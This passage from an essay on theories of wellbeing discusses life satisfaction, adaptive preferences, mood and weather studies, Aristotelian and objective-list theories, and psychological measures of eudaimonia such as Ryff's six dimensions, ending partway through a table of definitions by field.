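4. She can judge how her life is going only by comparing it with how she wants it to go, so life satisfaction and the fulfilment of global desires are the same thing.
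5. If she decides what makes her life go well, she can make it go perfectly just by deciding that it does.
6. Creatures that cannot judge their lives as a whole, such as dogs, have no wellbeing at all.
7. Both results are absurd, so the theory is false.

The fourth step seems to need more argument. A refugee may rate her current life 8 out of 10 because she compares it with the one she fled, even though it is far from the life she wants. Plant could say that she is using the wrong standard, but under the theory he is attacking, she chooses the standard.

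The fifth step also gives a reason to doubt the fourth. A woman who wants to spend her life painting cannot fulfil that desire by deciding that she has. Plant says much the same about the desire for a holiday in Tahiti, and the point applies equally to a desire about a whole life. If she can make herself satisfied by deciding to be, but cannot fulfil her global desires that way, the two theories are not the same.

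It is also doubtful that people can be satisfied at will. Plant writes that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, and that any reason would do, even that two is a prime number. But he could rate his life 10 out of 10 on a form without believing it. His objection is therefore weaker than he thinks, though it still has some force. Someone who really did believe it for a reason like that would meet Sumner's conditions if she knew all the facts and nobody had manipulated her, yet few people would say that she had the best possible life.

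The sixth step is harder to answer. Setting fire to a dog is obviously bad for the dog, whether or not it has a view of its life as a whole. A life satisfaction theorist could say that feelings matter for dogs and satisfaction matters for people. But if pain is bad for a dog because of how it feels, it is hard to see why the same would not be true for a person. She could count both feelings and satisfaction for people, but she would have given up the idea that each person decides what counts. Heathwood's version of the desire theory does not have this problem, since dogs want things.

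Plant criticises a theory of wellbeing, but he is happy for researchers to keep asking about life satisfaction. The question takes less than half a minute to answer, and people who define wellbeing differently often agree about which lives are going well.

### Contentment with too little

Many people gradually come to want less when they cannot get more. The political theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that their desires and contentment hide how badly off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without clean water, who seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged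 them to question it.

If the women wanted nothing better, a simple desire theorist has to say they were doing well. A theorist who counts informed desires can reply that the women would have wanted clean water if they had known what having it was like. Sumner can reply that a woman's satisfaction is not autonomous if she is satisfied only because she was brought up to expect nothing. But then someone has to decide whose satisfaction is authentic, and if a researcher decides, the verdict is no longer entirely the woman's own.

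The philosopher Harriet Baber questions whether most such women have adapted their desires. Someone who puts up with a bad situation may be choosing the best option she has, and would take a better one if offered. If so, the desire theory gives the right answer, because she has wanted something better all along. Baber is probably right about many people, but her argument does not cover those who would refuse the better option.

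Adaptation is not always bad, either. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has also changed her desires to fit what she can get, and most people would say that she has recovered rather than deceived herself. This makes some survey results hard to interpret. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, estimate that acquiring a severe disability lowers Australians' life satisfaction by only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. We cannot tell from the score alone whether disability is less bad for people than outsiders imagine, or whether people lower their standards and the score misses part of the loss.

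### Rain and the passing mood

Adaptation usually takes months or years, but people's answers might also depend on how they feel when asked. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments that psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*.

In the first, 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives, and then rated their life satisfaction. The experimenters told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that sad memories lowered satisfaction much less when students could blame the room for how they felt.

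In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, people rated their lives an average of 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days. When the interviewer first asked "By the way, how's the weather down there?", the difference disappeared. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as information about their lives unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause.

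A difference of 1.71 points is very large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that it is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who have just married and people who have just lost a spouse. The sample was also small, with only about 14 people for each combination of the two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call.

Much larger studies have found far smaller effects. Feddersen and colleagues matched about 90,000 answers from an Australian survey to local weather records. The same people answer the survey repeatedly, so the researchers could compare each person's answers on different days, which removes the effect of some people being more cheerful than others.

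| Comparison | Difference in life satisfaction (points) |
|---|---|
| Rainy and sunny days, Schwarz and Clore | 1.71 |
| Worst and best weather in the Australian data | 0.32 |
| Unemployed and employed | 0.20 |
| With and without a mild disability | 0.06 |
| A typical day and a noticeably sunnier one* | 0.01 |

*One standard deviation more sunlight.

Simonsohn calls the Australian effect "basically zero", while Feddersen and colleagues stress that it is statistically reliable. They mostly disagree about emphasis. A study of a million Americans found no effect of weather. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a study of nearly 30,000 people in China found a small effect.

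One could object that the 1983 interviewer chose unusual days, such as the first sunny ones after a long grey spell. Simonsohn answers that the difference came from low scores on the rainy days, which were not unusual because they followed several similar days. Schwarz's objection is better. He says that the original study was about mood, which the large studies did not measure. If weather hardly changes how people feel, we can learn little from those studies about the effect of a real change of mood. Even laboratory methods usually shift mood only slightly, as Diener, Cha and Oishi (2023) note in *Reinterpreting mood induction experiments*. In *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, people reported their feelings and satisfaction repeatedly during daily life. Their satisfaction ratings rose and fell with their feelings at the same moment, though this does not prove that the feelings caused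 the ratings.

Mood therefore probably adds some noise to each person's answer but has little effect on the average of a large survey. It could still mislead an evaluator who interviews people in a gloomy winter, runs a programme and interviews them again in spring. Programme effects can be small, so even a slight difference in the weather might matter. Comparing the participants with similar people interviewed at the same time would solve this.

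Mood also raises a problem of principle for anyone who thinks a person's own verdict settles how well her life is going, because that verdict may change from one day to the next. Sumner's information condition offers a way to choose between conflicting verdicts. If a student rates her life lower because of the rain, but would rate it higher once she noticed the cause, the higher rating is better informed. The 1983 interviewers may have helped people reach that rating by asking about the weather.

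## Aristotle and later objective theories: wellbeing as living well

According to objective theories of wellbeing, some things, such as having friends or being able to read, are good for a person in themselves, whatever she thinks of them. Whether she has them doesn't depend on the day's weather, which may change how she judges her life. Most of these theories descend from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC.

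Aristotle looks for the highest good, which people always choose for itself and never for the sake of anything else. He observes that everyone agrees this good is *eudaimonia*, or living well (English translators usually write "happiness"), but that people disagree about what it consists of. Even the same person may say it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

### The function argument

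To find out what living well consists of, Aristotle asks what the function of a human being is. His argument is roughly this:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function is whatever activity is peculiar to them.
4. The activity peculiar to them is reasoning and acting on reason.
5. To perform a function well is to perform it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
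6. Therefore the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue.

He adds that this activity has to fill a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

Aristotle argues that human beings have a function by pointing out that carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet. Neither comparison proves much, because carpenters have a function when other people want furniture and eyes have one because they serve the body, while human beings don't exist to meet someone else's demand and are not organs of anything larger. However, *ergon*, the Greek word translated as "function", can also mean "work". The premise is easier to accept if it means only that people have a characteristic way of living, as horses and oak trees do.

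Aristotle then rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses share, leaving reason. But being unique to humans is a poor test of value. Tax fraud is unique to humans without being good for us, and reasoning would be no less good for us if dolphins could reason as well as we do. More plausibly, reason matters because it shapes everything else people do, including how they eat and whom they marry.

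The step to virtue is also doubtful. The Greek word *aretê* covers excellence of any kind, including a lyre player's, so the argument does not yet show that people need justice or courage. A swindler who plans his frauds carefully seems to reason very well. Aristotle would call him clever but not wise, because wisdom requires the right goals as well as the means to reach them, and only good people see what those goals are. That will not persuade the swindler, but it may not have been meant to, since Aristotle says that his students must already have had a good upbringing.

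### Virtue, pleasure, friends and luck

Aristotle says that having virtues is not enough for living well, because a virtuous man might sleep all his life. He compares living well to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to those who compete, not to the strongest people present.

Aristotle thinks the virtuous life is also pleasant, because a just person enjoys acting justly. In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, he describes pleasure as completing an activity, and thinks the pleasure is only as good as that activity. If someone enjoys painting, he thinks her enjoyment is good because painting is a good activity, whereas a hedonist thinks painting is good for her because she enjoys it.

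The account explains less well why pain is bad. In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Dan Haybron (2007) asks whether the suffering of children with leukaemia is bad only because it stops them functioning well. Painkillers obviously help these children, even though the drugs may make them function even less well.

Aristotle describes three kinds of friendship, based on usefulness, pleasant company or goodness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*. Only friends of the last kind care about each other for the other's sake. He also writes in *Book 9* that nobody would choose to have the whole world if it meant being alone.

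Living well also takes luck. Priam, the king of Troy, prospered until old age and then lost his sons and his city, and Aristotle says that no one would call such a man happy. A good man in Priam's position will not become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful, but he will fall short of the best life. Money and friends help people act well, since a man with no money can hardly be generous. According to *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity*, scholars disagree about whether Aristotle counts such goods as part of happiness or only as necessary for it. If they are only necessary, an unused fortune adds nothing to its owner's wellbeing.

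### Admirable lives and lives that are good for their owners

In 1957 the philosopher P. Glassen objected that Aristotle wanted to know what is good *for* a human being, but his function argument shows at most what makes someone a good human being. The Dissoi Blogoi post *aristotle and immoralism* (2005) notes that some scholars regard this as the worst flaw in the *Ethics* and others are not bothered by it. The second reaction is understandable, since for trees the two questions seem to have the same answer. An oak with deep roots and healthy leaves is a good oak and is also doing well.

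A more virtuous life may not be better for the person who lives it. Haybron imagines Angela, a distinguished British diplomat of 62 who is about to retire to Tuscany, near her grandchildren. When a political crisis breaks out, her government asks her to take a post in which she might prevent a war. She accepts and works for another six years. The work is more virtuous than retirement and uses more of her abilities, so an Aristotelian apparently has to say that she is better off for taking it. Haybron thinks she plainly made a sacrifice.

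Some Aristotelians reply that a truly virtuous person never sees acting well as a loss. But suppose Angela's colleagues took her decision for granted and just demanded more of her. She would be right to feel insulted, and this makes sense only if she gave something up.

The two questions can also have different answers for wicked people. Genghis Khan had tens of millions of people killed and seems to have done very well out of it. Aristotelians answer that someone who cares about nobody leads a stunted life, and that no decent parent would want such a life for a child. Haybron accepts that a complete lack of concern for others may well impoverish a life. But he points out that a slaveholder in the American South could have had a loving family, good friends and the respect of his neighbours. It is hard to see how believing in human equality would have made him better off. Parents want their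 children to be both good and well off, so their wishes do not show that the two are the same.

This seems right, so anyone who wants to keep virtue as part of wellbeing needs a better reason than the function argument. The other things Aristotle valued, such as friendship and the use of one's abilities, are easier to defend, and his modern successors mostly start from those.

### Perfectionism

In philosophy, perfectionism about wellbeing is the view that it is good for people to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature. Perfectionists have to say which capacities are central and what exercising them involves.

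In 1993 Thomas Hurka counted a capacity as central if it belongs to the essence of being human. One such capacity is theoretical reason. He argued that people exercise it to a high degree when they have many true and justified beliefs that fit together in complex ways, and concluded that knowledge is good. In 2007 Richard Kraut started from living things in general. He argued that plants and animals flourish when their natural powers develop properly, and that people flourish when they develop theirs, which are emotional and social as well as intellectual. Kraut does not try to derive what is good from a purely factual description of human nature.

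They also disagree about Glassen's distinction. Hurka thinks philosophers should stop talking about what is "good for" people and ask only what is good, while Kraut would rather keep "good for" and do without plain "good".

Perfectionism is attractive because it seems to explain why things as different as knowledge and achievement are good for us. Hasko von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), doubts that it does. Suppose two scientists exercise their reason equally well, but misleading evidence leads one to a false conclusion. Only the other gains knowledge. Similarly, two inventors may work equally hard and skilfully on a flying machine, but one may fail through bad luck. Few inventors would agree with a perfectionist who said that success adds nothing to their wellbeing.

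She could also adjust her account of human capacities until it gave the right answer. But then, as von Kriegstein says, the theory could not support the list of goods, because she would have used the list to build it.

### Lists of goods

One could keep the list of goods without explaining why they are good. Fletcher separates theories of which things are good from theories of why they are good, and notes that Aristotle's theory is both. An objective list theory needs only to be the first. Fletcher treats hedonism as a list with one item.

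The obvious worry is that the choice of items is arbitrary. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to meet it with a test. Something belongs on the list if it passes all five of these conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it are glad of it, even if they did not want it before.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to see that it benefits them.
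- They miss it badly when they lose it.

Revenge fails, because the satisfaction soon fades. Health passes, although healthy people rarely think about it. Here are three of the lists that philosophers have proposed:

| Author | Goods |
|---|---|
| Parfit (1984, as suggestions) | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of beauty |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
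| Reichlin | Friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, health |

Reichlin says that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on every list, but knowledge is not on Fletcher's. Fletcher argues that including it would count the same good twice, because when knowledge is good for someone, she has achieved something or exercised an intellectual virtue. Some of this disagreement is therefore about how to divide up the goods. There is also real disagreement about what belongs on the list, since Reichlin leaves out virtue because it too often goes unrewarded, and doubts that pleasure belongs because it does not last. Requiring a good to last seems too strict, since a hot bath on a cold day is surely good for someone even if she has forgotten it by bedtime.

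The test may also pick out things that are not good in themselves. Most people want money, are glad to get it and miss it badly when it is gone. Money therefore passes the test unless the satisfaction it brings always fades, even though it is good only as a means.

Fletcher answers the charge of arbitrariness differently, saying that "all explanation stops somewhere". A hedonist cannot explain why pleasure is good either. This is fair, though hedonism has only one unexplained good and Fletcher's list has six. He tests each candidate by imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods, adding the candidate to one life, and asking whether that person is now better off. The answers are intuitions, as is the hedonist's belief that pleasure is good.

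### Goods that leave people cold

Railton's objection to conceptions of a person's good that are alienated from that person applies directly to objective list theories. If knowledge is good for everyone, it is apparently good even for a man who finds it tedious and always will.

Fletcher replies that every good on his list already involves the person's attitudes. Someone cannot have a friend without caring about him, or achieve something without aiming at it. Reichlin finds this inadequate, because someone may drift into a friendship and care about her friend without ever having wanted friendship in her life. Reichlin answers that most people who try the goods on his own list come to value them. He accepts that the goods would still improve the lives of the few who do not.

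Hybrid theories avoid even this. In 1984 Parfit suggested that what is good for people may be to have something worthwhile and to want or enjoy it. On such a view, knowledge does not benefit the bored man. Counting blades of grass does not benefit a woman who loves doing it either, if the activity is as worthless as it seems.

But requiring both can give implausible results. Suppose a scientist with severe depression develops a vaccine and feels nothing about it, then or later. If endorsement means enjoyment, the achievement was no good to her at all, which is hard to believe. If it is enough that she wanted to develop the vaccine, the hybrid theory can count the achievement as good for her. But it still doesn't easily explain why the hot bath is good for someone, since the bath is pleasant but not much of an objective good. Adding pleasure to the list of objective goods would fix this, but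 it would also bring the theory close to Fletcher's.

Critics also worry that objective theories license paternalism, because officials who know what is good for people may feel entitled to impose it. Fletcher points out that this does not follow, since something can be good for you even if nobody may force it on you. One can also add autonomy to the list of goods, so that forcing people to live better takes away part of what makes their lives good. These replies are correct, but a ministry that adopts a list will still tend to spend money on what is on it.

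### What people are able to do and be

The capability approach addresses this worry by focusing on opportunities. The economist Amartya Sen, who introduced it in a 1979 lecture, calls the things people do and are "functionings", such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A man who is fasting and a man who is starving may be equally hungry, but the fasting man could eat if he chose to.

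Sen argued that neither income nor satisfaction is a good guide to how people are doing. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than her neighbour to get to work, and people who have adapted to deprivation may feel satisfied despite it.

Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities and would leave the choice to public discussion. Martha Nussbaum, who draws on Aristotle, lists ten that she thinks every government should guarantee up to a minimum level. They include bodily health, being able to play, and some control over one's surroundings. Her list is a standard of justice as well as an account of living well, which is why it consists of opportunities. A government should perhaps make sure that everyone can take part in politics but leave people free not to.

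An opportunity may not be good for someone who never takes it. A woman who could easily make friends but never does is still lonely. Capabilities may therefore be the right thing for governments to provide, even if they are not all there is to wellbeing.

### What to collect

A researcher who accepts an objective theory should find out what people have achieved and what they are able to do. Other people can often check this. A school can test whether a girl can read, and a nurse can weigh her, whatever she says about her life. Opportunities are harder to observe because people may never take them. If few women in a town have jobs, a researcher cannot tell from the employment figures whether employers turn them away or they prefer to stay at home.

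One solution is to ask them. The ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published in 2012, has five questions, about feeling settled and secure, love and friendship, independence, achievement, and enjoyment. Each has four possible answers, which for love and friendship range from being able to have a lot of love, friendship and support to being unable to have any.

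Suppose a council starts a free bus service in a remote village. An evaluator who counts achievements will look for more visits to friends and more people in work. On the ICECAP-A, a man who can now visit his friends but prefers to stay at home may also count as better off. Life satisfaction might not change if the villagers had long ago got used to not travelling.

People report on their own opportunities in the questionnaire, so it loses some of the appeal that objective theories have as a basis for measurement. A woman who has never thought of working may say that she is able to achieve as much as she likes. The scoring also depends on people's opinions. To decide how much each answer should count towards a single score from 0 to 1, researchers showed members of the British public descriptions of people's capabilities and asked them to pick the best and worst feature of each.

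## Eudaimonia in psychology: six dimensions, three needs and many definitions

Psychologists had been measuring happiness for about twenty years when one of them, Carol Ryff (1989), complained in *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?* that they had chosen what to measure almost by accident. Her example is Norman Bradburn, whose 1969 book made the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings a standard measure of wellbeing. Bradburn was studying how social change affected people's lives and needed something to record. He chose happiness, and wrote that choosing well had more to do with intuition and luck than with science. He also cited Aristotle, whose word *eudaimonia* is usually translated as "happiness". Ryff suggests that if translators had written "realization of one's true potential" instead, psychologists might have spent those twenty years studying something quite different.

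A hedonist would say that Bradburn's choice was a good one, though it was accidental. But Ryff thought it had led researchers to neglect what she called positive functioning, which includes having a purpose, growing as a person and getting on well with others.

### Ryff's six dimensions

Other psychologists had already written a great deal about positive functioning. Abraham Maslow described people who "actualise" themselves, Carl Rogers the fully functioning person, and Erik Erikson the challenges people face at each stage of life. Few researchers had used these theories, partly because they lacked good questionnaires and partly because they offered so many different criteria. Ryff looked for points on which the theories agreed and found six. The sample statements below come from Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*.

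| Dimension | A high scorer | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-acceptance | Accepts her good and bad qualities and feels positive about her past | Looking at the story of my life, "I'm pleased with how things have turned out" |
| Positive relations with others | Has warm, trusting relationships and cares about other people's welfare | "I have not experienced many warm and trusting relationships with others"* |
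| Autonomy | Judges herself by her own standards and resists social pressure | "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions"* |
| Environmental mastery | Manages daily life and makes good use of her opportunities | "I am quite good at managing the many responsibilities of my daily life" |
| Purpose in life | Has goals and feels that her life has meaning | "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" |
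| Personal growth | Feels that she is still developing and is open to new experiences | "When I think about it, I haven't really improved much over the years"* |

*Agreeing with this statement lowers the score.

To build the scales, three writers produced about 80 statements for each dimension, half describing a high scorer and half a low one. Ryff threw out more than half, for reasons such as ambiguity or repetition. She gave the remaining 32 per dimension to 321 adults, who rated how far they agreed with each. She then dropped statements that matched another dimension better than their own, which left 20 for each. When 117 of the participants answered again six weeks later, the correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.88.

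The results partly supported her complaint. Life satisfaction correlated at only 0.26 with autonomy and 0.38 with personal growth, so the older questionnaires had missed something. But it correlated at 0.73 with self-acceptance, unsurprisingly, since being pleased with how your life has turned out is very close to being satisfied with it.

Critics have long asked why these six dimensions and no others should count, and Abdallah and Mahoney (2024) repeat the question in *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). Agreement among theorists is some evidence for the list, but these theorists came from similar backgrounds and may have shared prejudices. Maslow and Carl Jung, for example, both admired people who break free of convention, and a psychologist from a culture that valued conformity might have left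 autonomy off the list.

A philosopher would probably call the six dimensions an objective list, and could defend them as Fletcher defends his own list, by saying that explanation has to stop somewhere. The dimensions are further from Aristotle than the name "eudaimonia" suggests. Ryff (2018) says that the key ideals of eudaimonia are to be virtuous and to grow, but none of the six dimensions requires a person to be just or brave. Haybron's slaveholder, who had a loving family and his neighbours' respect, could probably have scored high on all of them. Anyone who doubts that virtue benefits the virtuous person will see the lack of a virtue requirement as an improvement.

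### Three needs, self-realisation and society

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have a shorter list. They developed self-determination theory to explain what motivates people, and argue that everyone has three basic psychological needs:

- **Autonomy** is the sense that you have chosen what you do and stand behind it.
- **Competence** is the sense that you can make progress towards goals you value.
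- **Relatedness** is the sense that you are close to people who care about you.

For example, questionnaires ask people whether they feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life" and whether "the people I care about also care about me".

Purpose and personal growth are not among Deci and Ryan's three needs, although Ryff considers them the most eudaimonic of her six dimensions. Deci and Ryan's followers mostly regard a sense of meaning as a result of living well.

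The two theories also use "autonomy" differently. A nun who has freely chosen to obey the rules of her order would probably score low on Ryff's scale, because she relies on other people's judgement for most important decisions. She could score high on a needs questionnaire, because she fully endorses the way she lives. Deci and Ryan's version is easier to defend as good for people everywhere. Abdallah and Mahoney cite evidence that it predicts wellbeing and educational success just as well in East Asia as in North America.

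The psychologist Alan Waterman has no fixed list of what people need. In 1984 he defined eudaimonia as the feelings that accompany behaviour directed towards self-realisation, meaning behaviour consistent with a person's true potential. He based this on the work of the philosopher David Norton, who took the *daimon*, or inner spirit, in the Greek word seriously. The questionnaire that Waterman and colleagues published in 2010 has 21 questions, including whether people know who they really are, put effort into pursuing excellence and become deeply involved in what they do.

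People differ in their potential, so one person may realise hers by helping others and another by making as much money as possible. Defining eudaimonia by each person's own potential therefore avoids imposing a single ideal on everyone. But a gifted forger may feel most himself when he is forging a painting, and a questionnaire cannot show whether forgery fulfils his potential or wastes it.

Ryff, Deci and Ryan, and Waterman all concentrate on the individual. Corey Keyes, who had worked with Ryff, argued in 1998 that functioning well also means functioning well in society, and added five dimensions of social wellbeing:

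| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Social integration | Feeling that you belong to a community |
| Social acceptance | Having a favourable view of other people |
| Social contribution | Believing that you have something to give to society |
| Social actualisation | Being hopeful about where society is heading |
| Social coherence | Caring about the world and feeling that you understand it |

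Integration and contribution are plausible additions, since it is hard to live well without belonging anywhere or being of use to anyone. Acceptance and actualisation are more doubtful. One acceptance statement is "I believe that people are kind". Someone living under a brutal government may correctly believe that many people around her are cruel and that things are getting worse. These beliefs may well make her miserable, but it is odd to count holding them as functioning badly.

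### Aims, actions, feelings and abilities

These psychologists disagree about what eudaimonia includes and what kind of thing it is. In 2014 Waterman and the psychologist Veronika Huta sorted definitions into four categories: orientations (a person's aims and values), behaviours (what she does), experiences (how she feels and sees her life) and functioning (how well she is actually doing, including her mental health and abilities).

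A medical student might want to be an excellent doctor, study every evening, feel that medicine is her calling and diagnose her patients correctly. She would do well in all four categories. Another might study just as hard but feel only dread, and a third might feel a powerful calling but keep getting the diagnosis wrong. Whether the second and third students have eudaimonia depends on which category the definition belongs to.

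Abdallah and Mahoney compare fifteen definitions in a similar way. They use three categories because functioning is hard to tell apart from behaviour and experience in self-reports. The table shows six of the fifteen, including ones by the psychologists Christopher Peterson, Michael Steger and Frank Martela.

| Definition of eudaimonia | What is central to it |
|---|---|
| An orientation towards meaning in life (Peterson and colleagues, 2005) | Motivation |
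| Striving to use and develop the best in oneself (Huta and Waterman, 2014) | Motivation |
| Striving for excellence based on one's unique potential (Ryff and Singer, 2008) | Behaviour |
| Efforts to make a lasting positive difference to oneself and others (Steger, 2016) | Behaviour |
| Feelings that accompany behaviour directed at self-realisation (Waterman, 1984) | Feeling |
| The psychological factors that everyone needs to do well and feel well (Martela and Ryan, 2023) | All three |

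Two of the fifteen definitions come from Waterman, who described eudaimonia as a feeling in 1984 and as a kind of striving thirty years later. Nine of the definitions centre on behaviour and only three on feelings, yet most researchers measure feelings. Ryff's scales include items on behaviour (being easily influenced by people with strong opinions), orientation (living one day at a time) and experience ("I feel I am in charge of the situation in which I live").

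Researchers also disagree about what eudaimonia consists of. Martela and Sheldon (2019) found at least 63 things that had been counted as part of it. Of the nine main theories that Abdallah and Mahoney compare, eight include meaning, eight autonomy and eight personal growth, but no element appears in all nine. A finding that "eudaimonia" improves with age could therefore depend on which questionnaire was used.

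Abdallah and Mahoney propose reserving "eudaimonia" for behaving and thinking in ways that typically promote one's own and others' long-term wellbeing. They would use "eudaimonic feelings" for the feelings that accompany this way of living, provided that people everywhere find them desirable. The carefree feeling of being drunk does not qualify, because drinking does not promote long-term wellbeing.

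Separating the feelings from the way of life is sensible, but including the wellbeing of others causes a problem. Abdallah and Mahoney say they want to know what makes a life good for the person living it. Angela, the diplomat who gave up her retirement to help prevent a war, did a great deal for the wellbeing of others. By their definition, she seems to have lived better as a result, even though she made a sacrifice. The definition partly measures how good someone's life is for everyone else, which is the same confusion Haybron found in Aristotle.

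### Part of wellbeing or a cause of it

Abdallah and Mahoney define eudaimonia by its results, which raises the question of whether it is part of wellbeing or only a cause of it. Supporters of self-determination theory have given both answers. In their 2001 review, Ryan and Deci mostly treated the three needs as causes, but they also defined eudaimonic wellbeing as being fully functioning, which Abdallah and Mahoney take to mean having one's needs satisfied. More recent work in the same tradition tends to describe the needs as causes. Snow (2023), by contrast, thinks the three needs and Ryff's six dimensions are constituents of eudaimonia and make Aristotle's abstract account more definite.

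Martela and Sheldon try to bring order to the many definitions of eudaimonia by proposing a three-stage sequence. Acting on certain values, motives and goals satisfies people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, which in turn raises their subjective wellbeing. They call the first two stages eudaimonic wellbeing, and recommend that national surveys measure need satisfaction alongside subjective wellbeing.

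The proposal has practical advantages. It replaces 63 candidates with three needs and justifies the choice by requiring that a need bring long-term benefits in health, growth and adaptation. It also helps explain results. If a new management style makes nurses less satisfied with their lives, a survey of their needs may show whether they feel less free, less capable or more alone, each of which calls for a different remedy.

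An experiment by Huta and Ryan fits the idea that wellbeing follows eudaimonic activity. Examples of eudaimonia in *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue* include doing one's best and exercising virtues such as kindness. Huta and Ryan randomly assigned people to pursue either hedonic or eudaimonic activities for ten days, as Heintzelman (2018) recounts in *Eudaimonia in the Contemporary Science of Subjective Well-Being*. Those assigned hedonic activities reported more benefits immediately afterwards, while those assigned eudaimonic activities reported greater wellbeing three months later.

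But evidence of this kind cannot settle whether need satisfaction is part of wellbeing. Something can be both a part and a cause of wellbeing, as friendship is if it is good in itself and also makes people happy. People with more autonomy would tend to be more satisfied whether autonomy were only a cause or also a part. The two views differ about cases in which the effect fails to appear. Suppose a woman leaves a comfortable life that her parents arranged and chooses her own work and friends, but ends up no happier and no more satisfied. Her autonomy still makes her better off in one way if it is part of wellbeing, but not if it is only a cause.

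Martela and Sheldon's argument seems to favour the second answer, even though they call need satisfaction a form of wellbeing. If the needs are included because of the benefits they bring, those benefits are what ultimately matter. Abdallah and Mahoney make a similar point about exercise, which public health officials monitor mainly because it improves health. Someone who believes autonomy is good in itself should want a different reason for including it.

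An evaluator adding up benefits has to decide whether competence is only a cause of wellbeing or also part of it. A training scheme might raise unemployed people's sense of competence by one point, which in turn raises their life satisfaction by half a point. If competence is only a cause, the benefit is half a point of life satisfaction, and adding the competence would count the same gain twice. But leaving it out would undervalue the scheme if competence is also part of wellbeing.

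### Feeling that you function well

Aristotle thought that other people could judge whether someone was living well. Heintzelman observes that psychologists turned eudaimonia, which had been an objective standard for philosophers, into a subjective state. But people can feel they have grown when they haven't. In 2008 the psychologists Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King made the related complaint that existing measures fail to capture what Aristotle meant.

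Some people would give wrong answers. A violinist who has improved a lot may have raised her standards even faster, and so agree that she hasn't really improved much over the years. A colleague who plays as he did at twenty may disagree with the same statement and get a higher score for personal growth. The cheerful man whose wife and friends secretly hate him will say that the people he cares about also care about him. A member of a doomsday cult may have a stronger sense of purpose than almost anyone.

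The objection is weaker for some dimensions than for others. If autonomy means standing behind what you do, nobody is better placed than you to report on it, and much the same is true of self-acceptance. Deci and Ryan's three needs all concern how people experience their lives, so questionnaires suit them fairly well. But this reply depends on making eudaimonia more subjective. The hated husband does feel a sense of relatedness, but his need for relatedness has been met only if that feeling is what counts.

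Another reply cites evidence about health. Ryff reports that people with a stronger sense of purpose were less likely to develop Alzheimer's disease or heart disease, or to have a stroke, in later life. They also lived longer, even after researchers adjusted for many other differences between people. Other studies link high scores on eudaimonic questionnaires to healthier levels of stress hormones, less inflammation and faster emotional recovery after seeing something unpleasant. The answers therefore cannot be meaningless, since they correlate with things that people do not report about themselves.

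Some of the link between purpose and health may run in the other direction, because a disease can reduce people's energy and disrupt their plans long before a doctor diagnoses it. Even if purpose does protect people, the feeling of purpose may be enough, in which case the cult member's heart might benefit as much as anyone's. Ordinary cheerfulness may be healthy too, and Ryff and her co-authors acknowledge that few health studies have measured both hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing. The health findings are a good reason to ask people about purpose, but they do not show that the answers measure how well people live.

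Ryff might not accept that they need to. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Advancing the Science of Well-Being*, object to using the word "wellbeing" for both objective facts, such as people's health and social position, and their psychological experience. On this view, her scales measure experience well. The position is consistent, but it gives up part of what made eudaimonia look like an alternative to happiness, because both would then be states of mind that a person could have while being badly mistaken about her life.

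The philosopher Anne Baril is more optimistic. In *The challenge of measuring well-being as philosophers conceive of it*, she argues that researchers can use existing scales of psychological wellbeing to measure how far someone has realised a basic good. This is reasonable if researchers treat the answers only as indicators of the good, not as the good itself. For example, a woman's report that she has trusting relationships is usually good evidence that she has them.

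The quality of the evidence depends on how often people misjudge themselves, which Ryff's original study could not show. Her participants completed both her scales and six older self-report measures, so someone with a flattering view of his life could have scored well on all of them. One of the older measures, a life satisfaction index from 1961, had a correlation of only 0.39 with clinicians' ratings. That may mean that people misjudged their own lives or that the clinicians did.

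## Pluralism: the view that no single definition is needed

Pluralists about wellbeing think that people with different purposes need different definitions of it, although philosophers have spent centuries looking for a single one. When a clinician and her patient disagree about how well the patient is doing, one of them may have misjudged the patient's life, or they may be answering different questions, in which case both could be right. Pluralists think the second case is common.

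### Five fields, five definitions

Researchers do define wellbeing differently from field to field. Here is one definition from each of five fields, with the job it mainly does.

| Field | Definition | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Having your preferences satisfied | Judging policies by what people choose or would pay for |
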